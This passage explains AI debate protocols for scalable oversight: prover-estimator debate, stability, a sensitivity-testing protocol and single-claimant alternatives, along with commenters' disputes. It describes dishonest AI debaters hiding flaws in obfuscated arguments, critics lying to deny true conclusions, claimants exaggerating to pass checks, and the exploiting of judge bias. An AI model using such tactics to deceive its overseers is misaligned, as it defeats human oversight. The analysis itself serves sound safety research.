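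A judge can infer more from a party's silence when that party would probably have had evidence to show if their claim were true. If a claimant with a true claim would have the supporting document 90% of the time, and a claimant with a false claim never would, failing to produce it divides the odds in the claimant's favour by ten. If the true claimant would have it only 20% of the time, the odds fall by a fifth. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that hearing both parties is better than an independent investigation by an arbitrator who is equally well informed on average, because the arbitrator can then allocate the burden of proof effectively.

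When both debaters are copies of one model, neither can locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument, so the critic's failure to point it out gives the judge almost no evidence that the argument is correct.

The burden of proof could instead depend on how much effort each side needs. *The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) models two advocates who pay to provide information, and finds that the best burden of proof favours the one with the higher costs. In debate, that would be the honest critic when the argument is obfuscated, because they would have to search a huge tree for a flaw that the claimant hid with little effort, and the honest claimant when the argument is true and complex, because they would have to prove every step against a critic who can object in one sentence. The judge would therefore need to know which kind of argument it was before deciding whom to favour. Prover-estimator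 debate puts the burden on the claimant in both cases, but it rewards the critic for how accurate their doubts are rather than for finding the flaw.

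## Prover-estimator debate: the claimant must show that the doubt is mistaken

In prover-estimator debate, the critic says how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find a flaw. The claimant can then gain only by showing that one of those probabilities is wrong. The name comes from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the claimant the prover and the critic the estimator.

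They compare the critic's task to code review. A reviewer often can't point to a bug but can say which parts of the code probably contain one and ask for tests of those parts. If the code works, its author can use the tests to show that the reviewer was too doubtful. If the code fails in a way that nobody can locate, the author doesn't know which doubts to dispute.

The first preprint appeared in June 2025. A corrected version followed in July 2026, with Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun as additional authors. It acknowledges that the first preprint's definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, and replaces the definition.

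### The rules

The debate has *d* levels, and the claimant splits each claim into *q* subclaims. The designer chooses the number ρ in advance, which sets the payments and limits how delicate an argument the claimant can safely use.

1. The claimant says whether the main claim is true, and the critic gives a probability that it is. A random draw then comes out "true" with that probability. If the draw matches the claimant's answer, the claimant gets 1 ÷ ρ^(*d*+1).
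2. The claimant says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims. Both debaters already accept the rule that combines them, such as "the claim is true if every subclaim is true".
3. The critic gives a forecast for the subclaims. This includes a probability for each one and how they go together, for example whether two of them are likely to be false at the same time.
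4. A second random draw picks a set of true and false answers from the forecast, and the rule turns them into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the critic's earlier probability was *p*, a claimant who said "too low" gets the verdict minus *p*, and one who said "too high" gets *p* minus the verdict. One who said "about right" gets nothing. At level *k*, the payment is divided by ρ^*k*.
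5. The claimant picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and the critic's probability for it.
6. After *d* splits, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true. The judge's answer takes the place of the random draw, and the claimant gets the full payment.

The levels count down from *d* to zero, so the payoffs grow by a factor of ρ at each level. The critic loses whatever the claimant gains.

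The payments in step 4 punish a critic for inconsistent forecasts. Suppose the critic says a claim is 40% likely to be true, then gives a forecast for the subclaims that makes it 90% likely. A claimant who said 40% was too low gets 0.5 on average, before the division by ρ^*k*. To avoid such losses, the critic has to keep its forecasts consistent down to the leaf, where the judge compares the last one with the truth.

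### Why hiding a flaw stops paying

Suppose a claimant defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. If the critic had to name the false one, it would be wrong nine times out of ten. In prover-estimator debate, it can say that the conclusion has no chance of being true and that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely, which gives every subclaim a 90% chance of being true. This forecast is consistent, so the claimant gets nothing from step 4. The claimant also misses the opening payment, because a draw with a 0% chance of "true" never matches its answer.

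The claimant still has to pick a subclaim. If the debate has only one level, the judge decides that subclaim next. Say the claimant picks at random and insists that 90% is too low:

- Nine times out of ten, the subclaim is true and the claimant gains 0.1.
- One time out of ten, it is false and the claimant loses 0.9.

These payments average out to zero, and so do the payments for saying "too high". If the claimant hides the flaw again by splitting the chosen subclaim into ten parts, the critic gives each part a 99% chance of being true. One part in a hundred is false, so the claimant still can't profit on average. In general, the critic gives each of *q* subclaims a 1/*q* chance of being false, then each of their parts a 1/*q*² chance, and so on.

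The critic therefore doesn't need to find the flaw. It only needs to be as uncertain about the flaw's location as the claimant is.

### How much an argument can magnify errors

Stability protects honest claimants from critics who spread small errors over many subclaims. Suppose the critic's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, where the truth is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. An argument is ρ-stable if the resulting probability for the conclusion is always within ρε of the truth:

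error in the conclusion ≤ ρ × largest error in any subclaim

This has to hold for every forecast, however the critic links its doubts. If ten true subclaims must all hold and the critic doubts each by 1%, it can claim that no two are ever false together. The chance that one is false is then 10%, so the argument needs a ρ of at least 10. Li and colleagues show that an argument whose *n* true subclaims must all hold needs ρ = *n*. When two thirds of a large set of studies support a conclusion that needs only a majority, ρ is about 4. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can calculate these values.

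The first preprint had a stricter requirement, that errors shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument in which believing each subclaim with 90% probability should mean believing the main claim with, say, 95%. This is reasonable if the subclaims fail independently. But a critic can say there is a 90% chance that they are all true and a 10% chance that they are all false. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, and so does the main claim.

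No argument can reduce this kind of error, so ρ is at least 1 whenever the conclusion depends on the subclaims. The old definition considered only critics whose doubt about each subclaim stayed small however the earlier subclaims turned out, while the new one covers every way of linking the doubts.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. Let V be the claimant's total payoff, E the average of V, and *n* the length of the question in bits.

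**Completeness.** Suppose the claimant can give a ρ-stable argument on at least a share 1 − γ of questions, and can correctly answer every subclaim in its arguments on at least a share 1 − γ. Then there is an honest strategy that, on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, guarantees

E[V] ≥ 1 ÷ ρ^(*d*+1)

against every critic, however much computing power the critic has.

**Soundness.** For every strategy the claimant might use, there is a critic who keeps the claimant's payoff, averaged over all questions, to

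E[V] ≤ P(the claimant's answer is correct) ÷ ρ^(*d*+1) + η

Here η is a small margin that the designer chooses. The proof gives the critic a circuit whose size is at most a constant times

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² ÷ η²

and each step of the circuit may run the claimant's own strategy. This half doesn't require the argument to be stable, so a dishonest claimant gains nothing by making its argument delicate.

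A claimant who answers 80% of questions correctly can therefore count on at most 80% of the guaranteed payoff, plus η. Suppose each condition for completeness fails on at most 1% of questions, η is 1% of the guaranteed payoff, and training leaves each debater within another 1% of its best payoff. The proof then implies that fewer than 5% of answers are wrong.

#### Why honesty pays for the critic

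The completeness half depends on how fast the critic can shrink its error and how fast the payments grow. If the critic's probability for a true claim is wrong by *e*, it can reduce the error by at most a factor of ρ at each level without becoming inconsistent. The payments grow by the same factor, so the critic gains nothing by delaying the loss. By the time the judge decides a leaf, the critic has lost at least *e* ÷ ρ^*d*. It gained only *e* ÷ ρ^(*d*+1) of the opening payment from the lie, which is smaller than that minimum loss by a factor of ρ.

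#### Whether anyone can find the honest critic

The soundness half says that a good critic exists, which is easier than finding one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it by correction:

1. Start with a forecast that treats every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely.
2. Look for a test, based on the claimant's strategy, that can tell the forecast from the true answers on average.
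3. Adjust the forecast to defeat that test, then look for another.

The paper proves that the corrections end after a limited number of steps. But each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain, so nobody can run this procedure. Training would have to find the critic some other way.

The circuit can also be enormous. With ten subclaims, 2^(3*q*) is about a billion, and with 20 it is about a billion billion. This factor appears because the critic gives a probability to every combination of answers, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations. The theorem therefore treats *q* as a small constant.

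The critic also depends on the claimant. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the claimant, so that the claimant always learns against a critic that has adapted to it. Li and colleagues consider this much less stable than training in a game where honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. They also point out that soundness holds only on average, so the claimant may still gain from lying about a particular question.

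### A dishonest critic attacks a true argument

A dishonest critic can give the same forecast for a true argument. Suppose ten subclaims must all hold, and the claimant knows that all ten are true. The designer has set ρ to 4, expecting most arguments to resemble the one about studies.

The dishonest critic says that the conclusion has no chance of being true and that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, so each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. That estimate is close to the truth for every subclaim, but the critic's estimate for the conclusion is completely wrong. The claimant picks one subclaim and splits it into ten more. The critic now says there is a 10% chance that exactly one of these is false, which makes each 99% likely to be true. At the next level, the critic's estimate for each subclaim rises to 99.9%.

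With two levels, the payment rules give the honest claimant:

- nothing from the opening draw, which always comes out "false";
- nothing on average from the consistency payments, because each forecast implies the critic's earlier probability;
- 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 at the leaf, when the judge finds that the subclaim is true.

With *d* levels, the claimant's total is 10^−*d*. An honest critic would have said that the conclusion was certainly true and lost only the opening payment, 4^−(*d*+1). The attack succeeds if it costs the critic less than honesty does:

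| Levels | Claimant's payoff under attack | Guaranteed payoff if ρ is 4 | Guaranteed payoff if ρ is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/16 | 1/100 |
| 2 | 1/100 | 1/64 | 1/1,000 |
| 3 | 1/1,000 | 1/256 | 1/10,000 |
| 6 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/16,384 | 1/10,000,000 |

With one level, the critic would lose less by being honest (1/16) than by lying (1/10). With two or more levels and ρ = 4, it would lose less by lying, because its error shrinks tenfold at each level while the payoffs grow only fourfold.

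The attack doesn't contradict the theorem, because the argument isn't 4-stable. But it can train the claimant to deny a true conclusion. At two levels, a claimant who says that the conclusion is false and then calls every forecast "about right" gets 1/64, while one who defends the conclusion gets 1/100.

An honest claimant's payoff also becomes harder to tell from a liar's. At five levels, the honest claimant gets 1/100,000. If η is 5% of the guaranteed payoff, the theorem allows a claimant who is always wrong to average about 1/82,000.

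### What it costs to stop the attack

Setting ρ to 10 restores the guarantee because the payoffs now grow as fast as the critic can shrink its errors. At two levels, the critic loses 1/100 by lying but only 1/1,000 by admitting that the conclusion is true. A claimant who gives up and calls every forecast "about right" gets only 1/1,000.

But this makes the training signal much weaker. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal. With six levels, this is about 4,000 debates if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 10. An argument with six levels of ten subclaims also has a million leaves, so when ρ is 10 the protocol saves no work compared with picking branches at random.

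The critic also needs more computing power, because η has to shrink along with the guaranteed payoff. At two levels, raising ρ from 4 to 10 makes that payoff almost 16 times smaller. The bound on the critic's size grows as 1/η², so it rises by a factor of about 244.

Splitting the argument differently doesn't avoid this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a simple way to divide any written proof by cutting it in half and requiring both halves to be correct. Each split then needs a ρ of only 2. But a proof with 1,024 steps has ten levels of splits, so the number of debates is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is still the number of steps. A dishonest critic would halve its error at each level and be wrong by only 1/1,024 at the leaf.

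#### What still depends on the truth

The claimant's payoffs differ between true and obfuscated arguments, even when the critic gives the same forecast for both. Suppose the critic gives a leaf a 99% chance of being true and the claimant says this is too low. If the argument is true, the claimant gains 0.01 every time. If it is obfuscated and has one false leaf in a hundred, the claimant gains 0.01 in 99 of every 100 debates and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero.

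Prover-estimator debate therefore passes a test that an unpenalized complexity objection fails, because the critic's payoff depends on whether its doubts are accurate. But for arguments in which every part must hold, accuracy changes the payoff very little, by 1/100 after two levels and by one in a million after six.

A slightly unreliable judge can eliminate a difference this small. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, an honest claimant disputing a 99% forecast gains 0.01 in 99 cases and loses 0.99 in one, so it breaks even, just like the obfuscator. The claimant can still gain with a somewhat less reliable judge under this payment rule than under the logarithmic score in the physics debates. If the critic gives a true leaf a 96% chance, the claimant gains on average whenever the judge is more than 96% likely to accept it, while the threshold in the earlier example was about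 98.9%.

Besides random mistakes, systematic bias in the judge is a danger. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. He thought the claimant could choose subclaims that exploited this bias, so that the critic would have to either disagree with the judge or contradict itself. Irving replied that systematic bias could make even a complete check of every branch unsafe, regardless of the debate rules.

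### Choosing to reject unstable arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say stability is necessary "only for usefulness, not safety". In other words, they tolerate more false rejections to keep false acceptances low.

Unstable arguments are rejected through payoffs, without anyone having to label them unstable. If the claimant can't find stable arguments that it knows how to defend, its average payoff can fall below what an honest, well-supported claimant would get. A developer can watch for this and decline to rely on the system. The developer would learn that training had failed, but not whether the claimant was lying or was telling the truth with arguments that were too delicate.

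The main reason given for this choice is that human judgement is fallible. If people can't judge each piece of evidence precisely, they have little reason to trust a conclusion that a small error in one piece would overturn. Scientists already check for this when they combine studies, by removing one study at a time and seeing whether the overall result changes.

This is a good reason to distrust a long chain of rough judgements, but it doesn't apply so well to a correct mathematical proof, where the conclusion depends on every step and every step is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the possibility that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This would help with proofs that somebody can write in Lean, but not with a legal or engineering argument that has many essential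 steps and no formal version.

Software may also be a difficult case, even though it is the paper's main example. A claim that a program is correct usually requires every important function to work, so one bug can make it false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the claimant to provide enough tests that the code still looks sound when the critic doubts any one of them. The argument then rests on overlapping evidence instead of a list of essential steps, and the result depends on whether that evidence is independent.

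Buhl and colleagues found the same gap when they sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe to use. Their sketch relies on a process that would explore every branch of a debate and ask a simulated human to judge every leaf. Debate would only approximate this process, so the sketch needs the claim that small errors in the inputs won't change the process's results. They left the evidence for this claim blank because they didn't know how to support it. They suggest that researchers might make an unstable process stable, but would then have to show that the two versions give nearly the same answers.

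They also identify a weakness that stability doesn't cover. A claimant could use one word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but the argument is invalid. The judge sees only one leaf, so they may never notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination would catch some of these cases, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

### The dispute over completeness

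Beth Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading".

Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case sketch, asked why and suggested two possible reasons. Barnes might already have known that obfuscation threatened only completeness, in which case the result should still be significant news to most other people who knew about the problem. Or she might think that the proof was too weak to matter in practice, because it shows only that a small enough critic exists.

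Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. Her 2020 post with Christiano had asked how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the new protocol solved that post's examples.

The arithmetic supports her on those examples. The physics trees and the primality proof depend on steps that must all be right, so the protocol can't judge them with much less work than random checks would take. Discussing the first preprint, Barnes told another commenter that arguments of this kind were "out". The corrected version can admit them, but only with a high ρ and many more debates.

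Pfau also has a point, because the protocol lets honest claimants win with stable arguments, including those with far more leaves than anyone could check. If ρ is 4 and each claim splits into 99 subclaims, three levels of splitting produce almost a million leaves, but training needs only on the order of 64 debates for a useful signal. How much this helps depends on how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that their work doesn't settle this.

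Pfau proposed testing this by having debaters see a textbook proof and argue about whether it used a certain theorem, while the judge saw only the debate. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest debater would have to explain what made one approach more natural than the other. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that setting. He thought debate's practical value would depend on how much training costs, because he expects models to carry over a fair amount of reliability from questions with checkable answers anyway.

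Barnes saw a trade-off between stability and length. In her view, the deciding factor is how quickly the judge gets evidence about which debater is dishonest as the debate explores the tree. The corrected theorem's estimate of ρ^*d* debates quantifies this trade-off, since an argument with few levels can tolerate a higher ρ than one with many.

Irving agreed that arguments must be stable and compact, and added that the claimant must know the answers to its subclaims. Otherwise a debater could use algebraic tricks to restate a question so that it had plenty of independent evidence, all about statements nobody could evaluate.

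The critic also needs to know what the claimant knows. A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what would happen if the claimant knew where the flaw was and the critic didn't. Suppose the claimant knows that the seventh of the ten subclaims in the false argument is the false one, and the critic gives it a 90% chance of being true. The claimant picks that subclaim, says that 90% is too high, and gains 0.9 when the judge finds that it is false. The claimant is therefore rewarded for exposing a flaw in its own argument, even though it began by giving the wrong answer.

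Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have access to the same heuristics, as they would if they were the same or similar models. He thinks a claimant shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from a similar model that can see its reasoning or its context. If the claimant is a very different or stronger model, he expects that it can handle some arguments in ways the critic can't defend against.

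## Testing how sensitive an argument is to a few errors

Prover-estimator debate detects delicate arguments only indirectly, through payoffs that are too low. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that tests for delicacy at every level of the debate. The critic may object that the argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. A calculation can settle this objection, unlike an objection about complexity. If the argument passes, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, so it doesn't have to find a flaw or estimate how likely each subclaim is.

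In one example, an AI agent doing social science research claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone accepts that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers support it. Each subclaim is that one of these papers is correct and supports the assumption.

### The rules

The designer first fixes the number of levels *d*, a limit ρ on sensitivity, and a rule for combining the answers to subclaims, such as a majority vote. The claimant answers the main question. At each level:

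1. The claimant splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and says whether each one is true. If these answers don't combine into the answer it has already given, it loses.
2. The critic calculates the argument's fractional block sensitivity. If this is above ρ, the claimant loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic draws one subclaim at random and the debate continues with that subclaim.

After *d* levels, the judge decides the last subclaim. The claimant wins if the judge agrees with its answer.

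### Fractional block sensitivity

A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing the claimant's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity can be defined by a game in which one player hides errors in a sensitive set and the other picks a single subclaim, trying to find an error. The hider varies the set so that no subclaim is wrong very often, while the searcher concentrates on subclaims that the hider can't easily avoid. If the searcher succeeds with probability 1/R when both play as well as possible, the fractional block sensitivity is R.

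Each player's problem is a linear program. The hider gives every sensitive set B a weight w(B) of at least zero and makes the total as large as possible, while the sets containing any one subclaim may weigh at most 1 together:

maximize Σ w(B), where for every subclaim *i* the sets containing *i* have total weight ≤ 1

The searcher gives every subclaim a weight t(*i*) of at least zero and makes the total as small as possible, while every sensitive set must weigh at least 1:

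minimize Σ t(*i*), where for every sensitive set B the subclaims in B have total weight ≥ 1

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes these as a packing problem and a hitting problem. They are duals, so their best totals are equal. The critic plays the searcher and draws subclaim *i* with probability t(*i*) divided by the sum of all the weights.

If the hider may use only whole-number weights, the result is ordinary block sensitivity, as *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) notes. Block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive sets that can be chosen so that no two share a subclaim.

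These measures come from research on how much of an input a checker has to read. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) defines a related measure, randomized certificate complexity, as the smallest expected number of queries a randomized checker can make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, calculated from the correct answers, is at most ρ.

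### Three arguments with 99 subclaims

Suppose the claimant says that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption, where a majority is enough. To reverse the majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, which leaves 49. The searcher can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 no weight, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. The hider can match this by choosing 17 of the 66 at random. The critic therefore draws one of the 66 papers at random and has at least a 26% chance of hitting an error if the conclusion is false. It ignores the other 33 because errors there could only add support. (Ordinary block sensitivity would be 3, since 66 papers contain only three separate groups of 17.)

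If the claimant says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, one error is enough to reverse the majority. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. If the claim requires all 99 subclaims to be true, the sensitivity is 99.

With three levels, all three kinds of argument have 99³ = 970,299 leaves, but the number of debates needed to catch a false conclusion varies enormously:

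| What the claimant says at each level | Sensitivity | Order of the number of debates | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 3.9 | 59 | about 174 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are needed | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

In the last row, it would take less work to check every leaf once.

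The critic can draw some claims more often than others. Suppose the assumption holds only if a single theorem is true and most of the papers support the assumption. The theorem needs a weight of 1 because an error in it alone reverses the conclusion. The total weight rises to 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9, so the critic draws the theorem about 20% of the time and each of the 66 papers about 1.2% of the time.

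### Why random draws catch a false conclusion

Suppose the claimant gives a false answer at some level and its argument passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims it answered wrongly.

- B can't be empty. If every answer were correct, the combining rule would give the correct conclusion, but it gave a false one.
- Reversing the answers in B makes them all correct, which makes the conclusion correct too. B is therefore a sensitive set.
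- Every sensitive set weighs at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ. The critic draws a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

When that happens, the debate continues with another false answer and the same reasoning applies. After *d* levels, the probability that the debate reaches a leaf the claimant has answered wrongly, or that the claimant has already lost, is at least

1/ρ × 1/ρ × ... × 1/ρ = ρ^−*d*

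At no point does the critic need to know what B contains.

An honest claimant wins every debate if it can split the question into subclaims that keep the sensitivity within the limit at every level, and can answer all of them correctly. Its answers then combine correctly, and its answer to whichever subclaim the critic picks is correct, so the judge agrees with it at the end. In the example with 99 papers, the claimant has to answer 297 subclaims in each three-level debate.

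#### What this adds to prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the critic has to adapt to the claimant, and with 99 subclaims the bound on the critic's size would contain a factor of about 10⁸⁹. Here the critic follows the same procedure against every claimant. Even a claimant that is far more capable than the critic, and knows exactly where the flaw in its argument is, can't steer the debate away from that flaw, so training doesn't have to keep the critic ahead of the claimant.

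The guarantee also holds for each individual question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and five colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Three months later, four of the six published this protocol, which does not use average-case analysis for the same class of problems.

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is right for a claimant who stays within the limit, because it can't do better than win every time. But the term is slightly too strong for the critic, because a critic who knew which subclaim was false would do better to pick it every time than to draw at random. The proof establishes only a minimum chance of success for the critic, whatever the claimant does.

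That minimum can be small. At 1 in 59, a dishonest claimant still wins about 98% of single debates, so the designer has to require a claimant to win many in a row. But if the judge errs at random on 1% of leaves, even an honest claimant has an 83% chance of losing at least one of 174 debates. The designer would then need more debates to compare loss rates, which would be 1% for the honest claimant and might be as low as 2.7% for the dishonest one. The theorem avoids this problem by treating the judge's answer to each leaf as fixed and correct.

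### What a dishonest critic can still do

A dishonest critic can't win by falsely objecting that an argument is too sensitive. To support the objection, the critic can list sensitive sets with weights that add up to more than ρ. Anyone can check the list by reversing the answers in each set, applying the combining rule and adding up the weights on each subclaim. If 50 of 99 papers support the claim, which is a bare majority, the list contains 50 sets of one paper each. If 66 papers support it, no valid list can add up to more than 66/17, because every sensitive set contains at least 17 of them.

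An unproven complexity objection depends on whether the judge believes the critic. This one doesn't, so the designer doesn't have to penalize failed objections.

But the calculation can be hard for an honest critic. Ninety-nine subclaims have about 6 × 10²⁹ subsets, far too many to examine one by one. The calculation is easy for majority votes and for claims that need every part, because the subclaims are interchangeable. If the rule for combining subclaims is complicated, the critic might fail to notice that a false argument is over the limit.

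The objection's success also doesn't show whether the conclusion is true, because it succeeds equally against correct and false arguments with a sensitivity of 50. The symmetry objection therefore still applies above the limit, where the judge rejects every argument, making the false acceptance rate zero and the false rejection rate 100%. Below the limit, an honest claimant always wins and a dishonest one sometimes loses, so with enough debates the sum of the two error rates can be close to zero.

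#### An incentive to exaggerate

The critic calculates sensitivity from the claimant's answers, which may be wrong. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the limit is 4 and the debate has one level. A claimant that reports this honestly loses immediately, even though its conclusion is true. If it says that 66 papers do, it passes the test, and the critic then has a 16/66 (24%) chance of drawing one of the 16 papers the claimant lied about.

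If only 49 papers support the assumption, the conclusion is false and the claimant has to lie about 17 papers. The critic catches a lie 26% of the time, so a single debate treats the two claimants almost identically and rewards the one with the true conclusion for exaggerating. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only that false conclusions lose some of the time and that honest arguments within the limit win. Over repeated debates, the critic would catch both claimants.

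### Setting the limit

Li and colleagues describe the choice of ρ as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and the computation needed to verify them. Raising ρ reduces false rejections. It also means more debates, because a dishonest claimant can choose the most delicate argument that the limit allows. For claims about a majority of 99 papers, with three levels:

| Limit ρ | Fewest supporting papers that pass | Order of the number of debates |
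|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 8 |
| 4 | 66 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 125,000 |

A claimant who truthfully reports 65 supporting papers loses if the limit is 4. The claimant would win with a limit of 10, but the designer would then need about 16 times as many debates.

The number of levels, *d*, matters as much as the limit, ρ. The argument built from A, B and C has a sensitivity of only 2 at each level, so if the designer allows ten levels, it passes the test with any limit of 2 or more. Random draws then do no better than guessing at every fork. A designer who can run 64 debates has to keep ρ^*d* near 64, for example with three levels and a limit of 4.

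If every leaf of an argument must be true, this limit effectively caps the argument's length. With three levels and a limit of 4, the argument can have at most 4³ = 64 leaves, so a correct proof with 10,000 essential steps is rejected. But the same limit allows the far larger trees built from two-thirds majorities, which an ordinary length cap would also reject.

### Disputes about how the subclaims combine

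The proof assumes that correct answers to the subclaims always lead to the correct conclusion. If the combining rule is wrong, a claimant can answer every subclaim truthfully, reach a false conclusion and never lose. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug, but the only large and careful trial shows that it doesn't work. If the studies are combined by majority vote, the claimant passes the sensitivity test, and the judge agrees with the claimant at every leaf because each statement about an individual study is true. The honest critic objects to settling this question by majority vote.

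In Li and colleagues' proposal, all parties agree on a simple combining rule before the debate starts. The rule can also reject a proposed way of splitting a claim, and the debater who proposed it then loses immediately. People must be able to verify easily that the rule works. Li and colleagues accept that the rule may therefore reject some valid splits that are hard to verify, but think it can still be useful if it accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

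This brings back some of the original problem. A correct argument might have subclaims that are all easy to check, but need a long explanation of why they imply the conclusion. The judge can reject the split, which is a false rejection, or hear arguments about it, in which a dishonest critic can again say that the explanation is too complex to trust. The sensitivity calculation can't help until the parties have agreed on a rule.

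The claimant will also want the available rule that is least sensitive to errors. A claim that 99 functions in a program all work has a sensitivity of 99. "Most of these 99 tests support the program" might have a sensitivity of 4, but it is a sound replacement only if passing most of the tests shows that the program works.

### Why more clever questioning can't help much

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same argument if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. They combine the judge's checking procedure and the honest critic into one checker, show it the whole tree and let it talk to the claimant. The checker may ask *m* questions about the leaves, choosing each one after hearing the earlier answers.

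Suppose every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. The whole tree then has a sensitivity of at least ρ^*d*. Some leaves attract more of the checker's questions than others, and the hider can take advantage of this. At least one sensitive set of leaves is so neglected that the checker asks about any of it with probability at most *m* ÷ ρ^*d*. Now reverse the correct answers to the leaves in that set and leave the rest alone. The conclusion reverses, but the checker notices nothing unless it asks about one of those leaves. Its chance of accepting the argument changes by at most

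*m* ÷ ρ^*d*

A checker that is right 95% of the time in both situations must therefore ask at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* questions. With three levels, the minimum is 53 questions for the majority of 66 and about 873,000 for the claim that needs all 99. The protocol uses 174 debates in the first case, about 3.3 times the minimum.

This lower bound is consistent with the earlier result that a judge can settle a fully written argument by checking a single step. In that result, the critic reads the whole argument to find the step, and the lower bound counts the critic's questions as well as the judge's.

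The bound requires every leaf to be a different question, since otherwise one answer could settle many leaves. It also assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the checker can learn an answer only by asking for it and can't rule out any pattern of answers beforehand. In practice, someone might know that certain kinds of error are rare or tend to occur together, and the bound doesn't apply to a checker that can use this knowledge.

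Li and colleagues suggest two ways around the limit. A protocol might make some use of the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the claimant, which theirs largely ignores, or it might relax the black-box assumption. Classical results in complexity theory gain a great deal of power from looking at how a computation works instead of just asking for its outputs. For a person, this would mean something like reading the code of human judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible, though they think a weaker relaxation might help.

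### Removing the critic

The honest critic in this protocol only does a calculation and draws a random number, which an ordinary program could do. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows more generally that if the honest critic in a debate is efficient, a protocol with a single claimant can replace the debate and give the same guarantees.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design protocols that have one claimant and no critic from the start, so nobody can raise a dishonest objection. They criticize debate for needing two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful.

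One of their protocols is for computations that are ε-robust, which means that the result stays the same if at most a share ε of the human answers are wrong. It has four steps:

1. The claimant carries out the whole computation and records every question for a person, along with the answer.
2. It sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
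3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that a record with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the claimant reveal them and asks a person whether the answers are right.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that all the sampled entries look correct is at most 1/e², or about 14%. If fewer are wrong, the result is still correct because the computation is robust. Repeating the procedure reduces the chance of error further.

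This is random checking again, but here robustness guarantees that a false result requires many errors. A majority of 66 out of 99 answers still holds if 16 of the answers are wrong, so 2/ε is about 12.4 and the verifier checks 13 entries. If the result is false, each check has about a 17% chance of finding an error, because the verifier samples from all 99 answers. The chance is 26% when the critic samples only from the 66.

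The difference is much larger when one subclaim matters more than the rest. In the example with the theorem and 99 papers, a single error about the theorem reverses the conclusion, so ε must be below 1/100 and the recipe requires more than 200 checks of 100 answers. The critic in the sensitivity protocol would instead draw the theorem more often. Li and colleagues show that any ε-robust rule has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, and describe robustness as the special case in which every subclaim gets the same weight.

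The two approaches still suit different tasks. Chen and colleagues' protocol requires a complete description of the computation before it starts, and the claimant has to carry out all of it. In the sensitivity protocol, the claimant can decide how to split each claim as the debate proceeds and never has to expand most of the tree. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task when the verifier doesn't have a description of it, which would include tasks that people don't know how to do, and which realistic tasks are robust, which they leave to future experiments.

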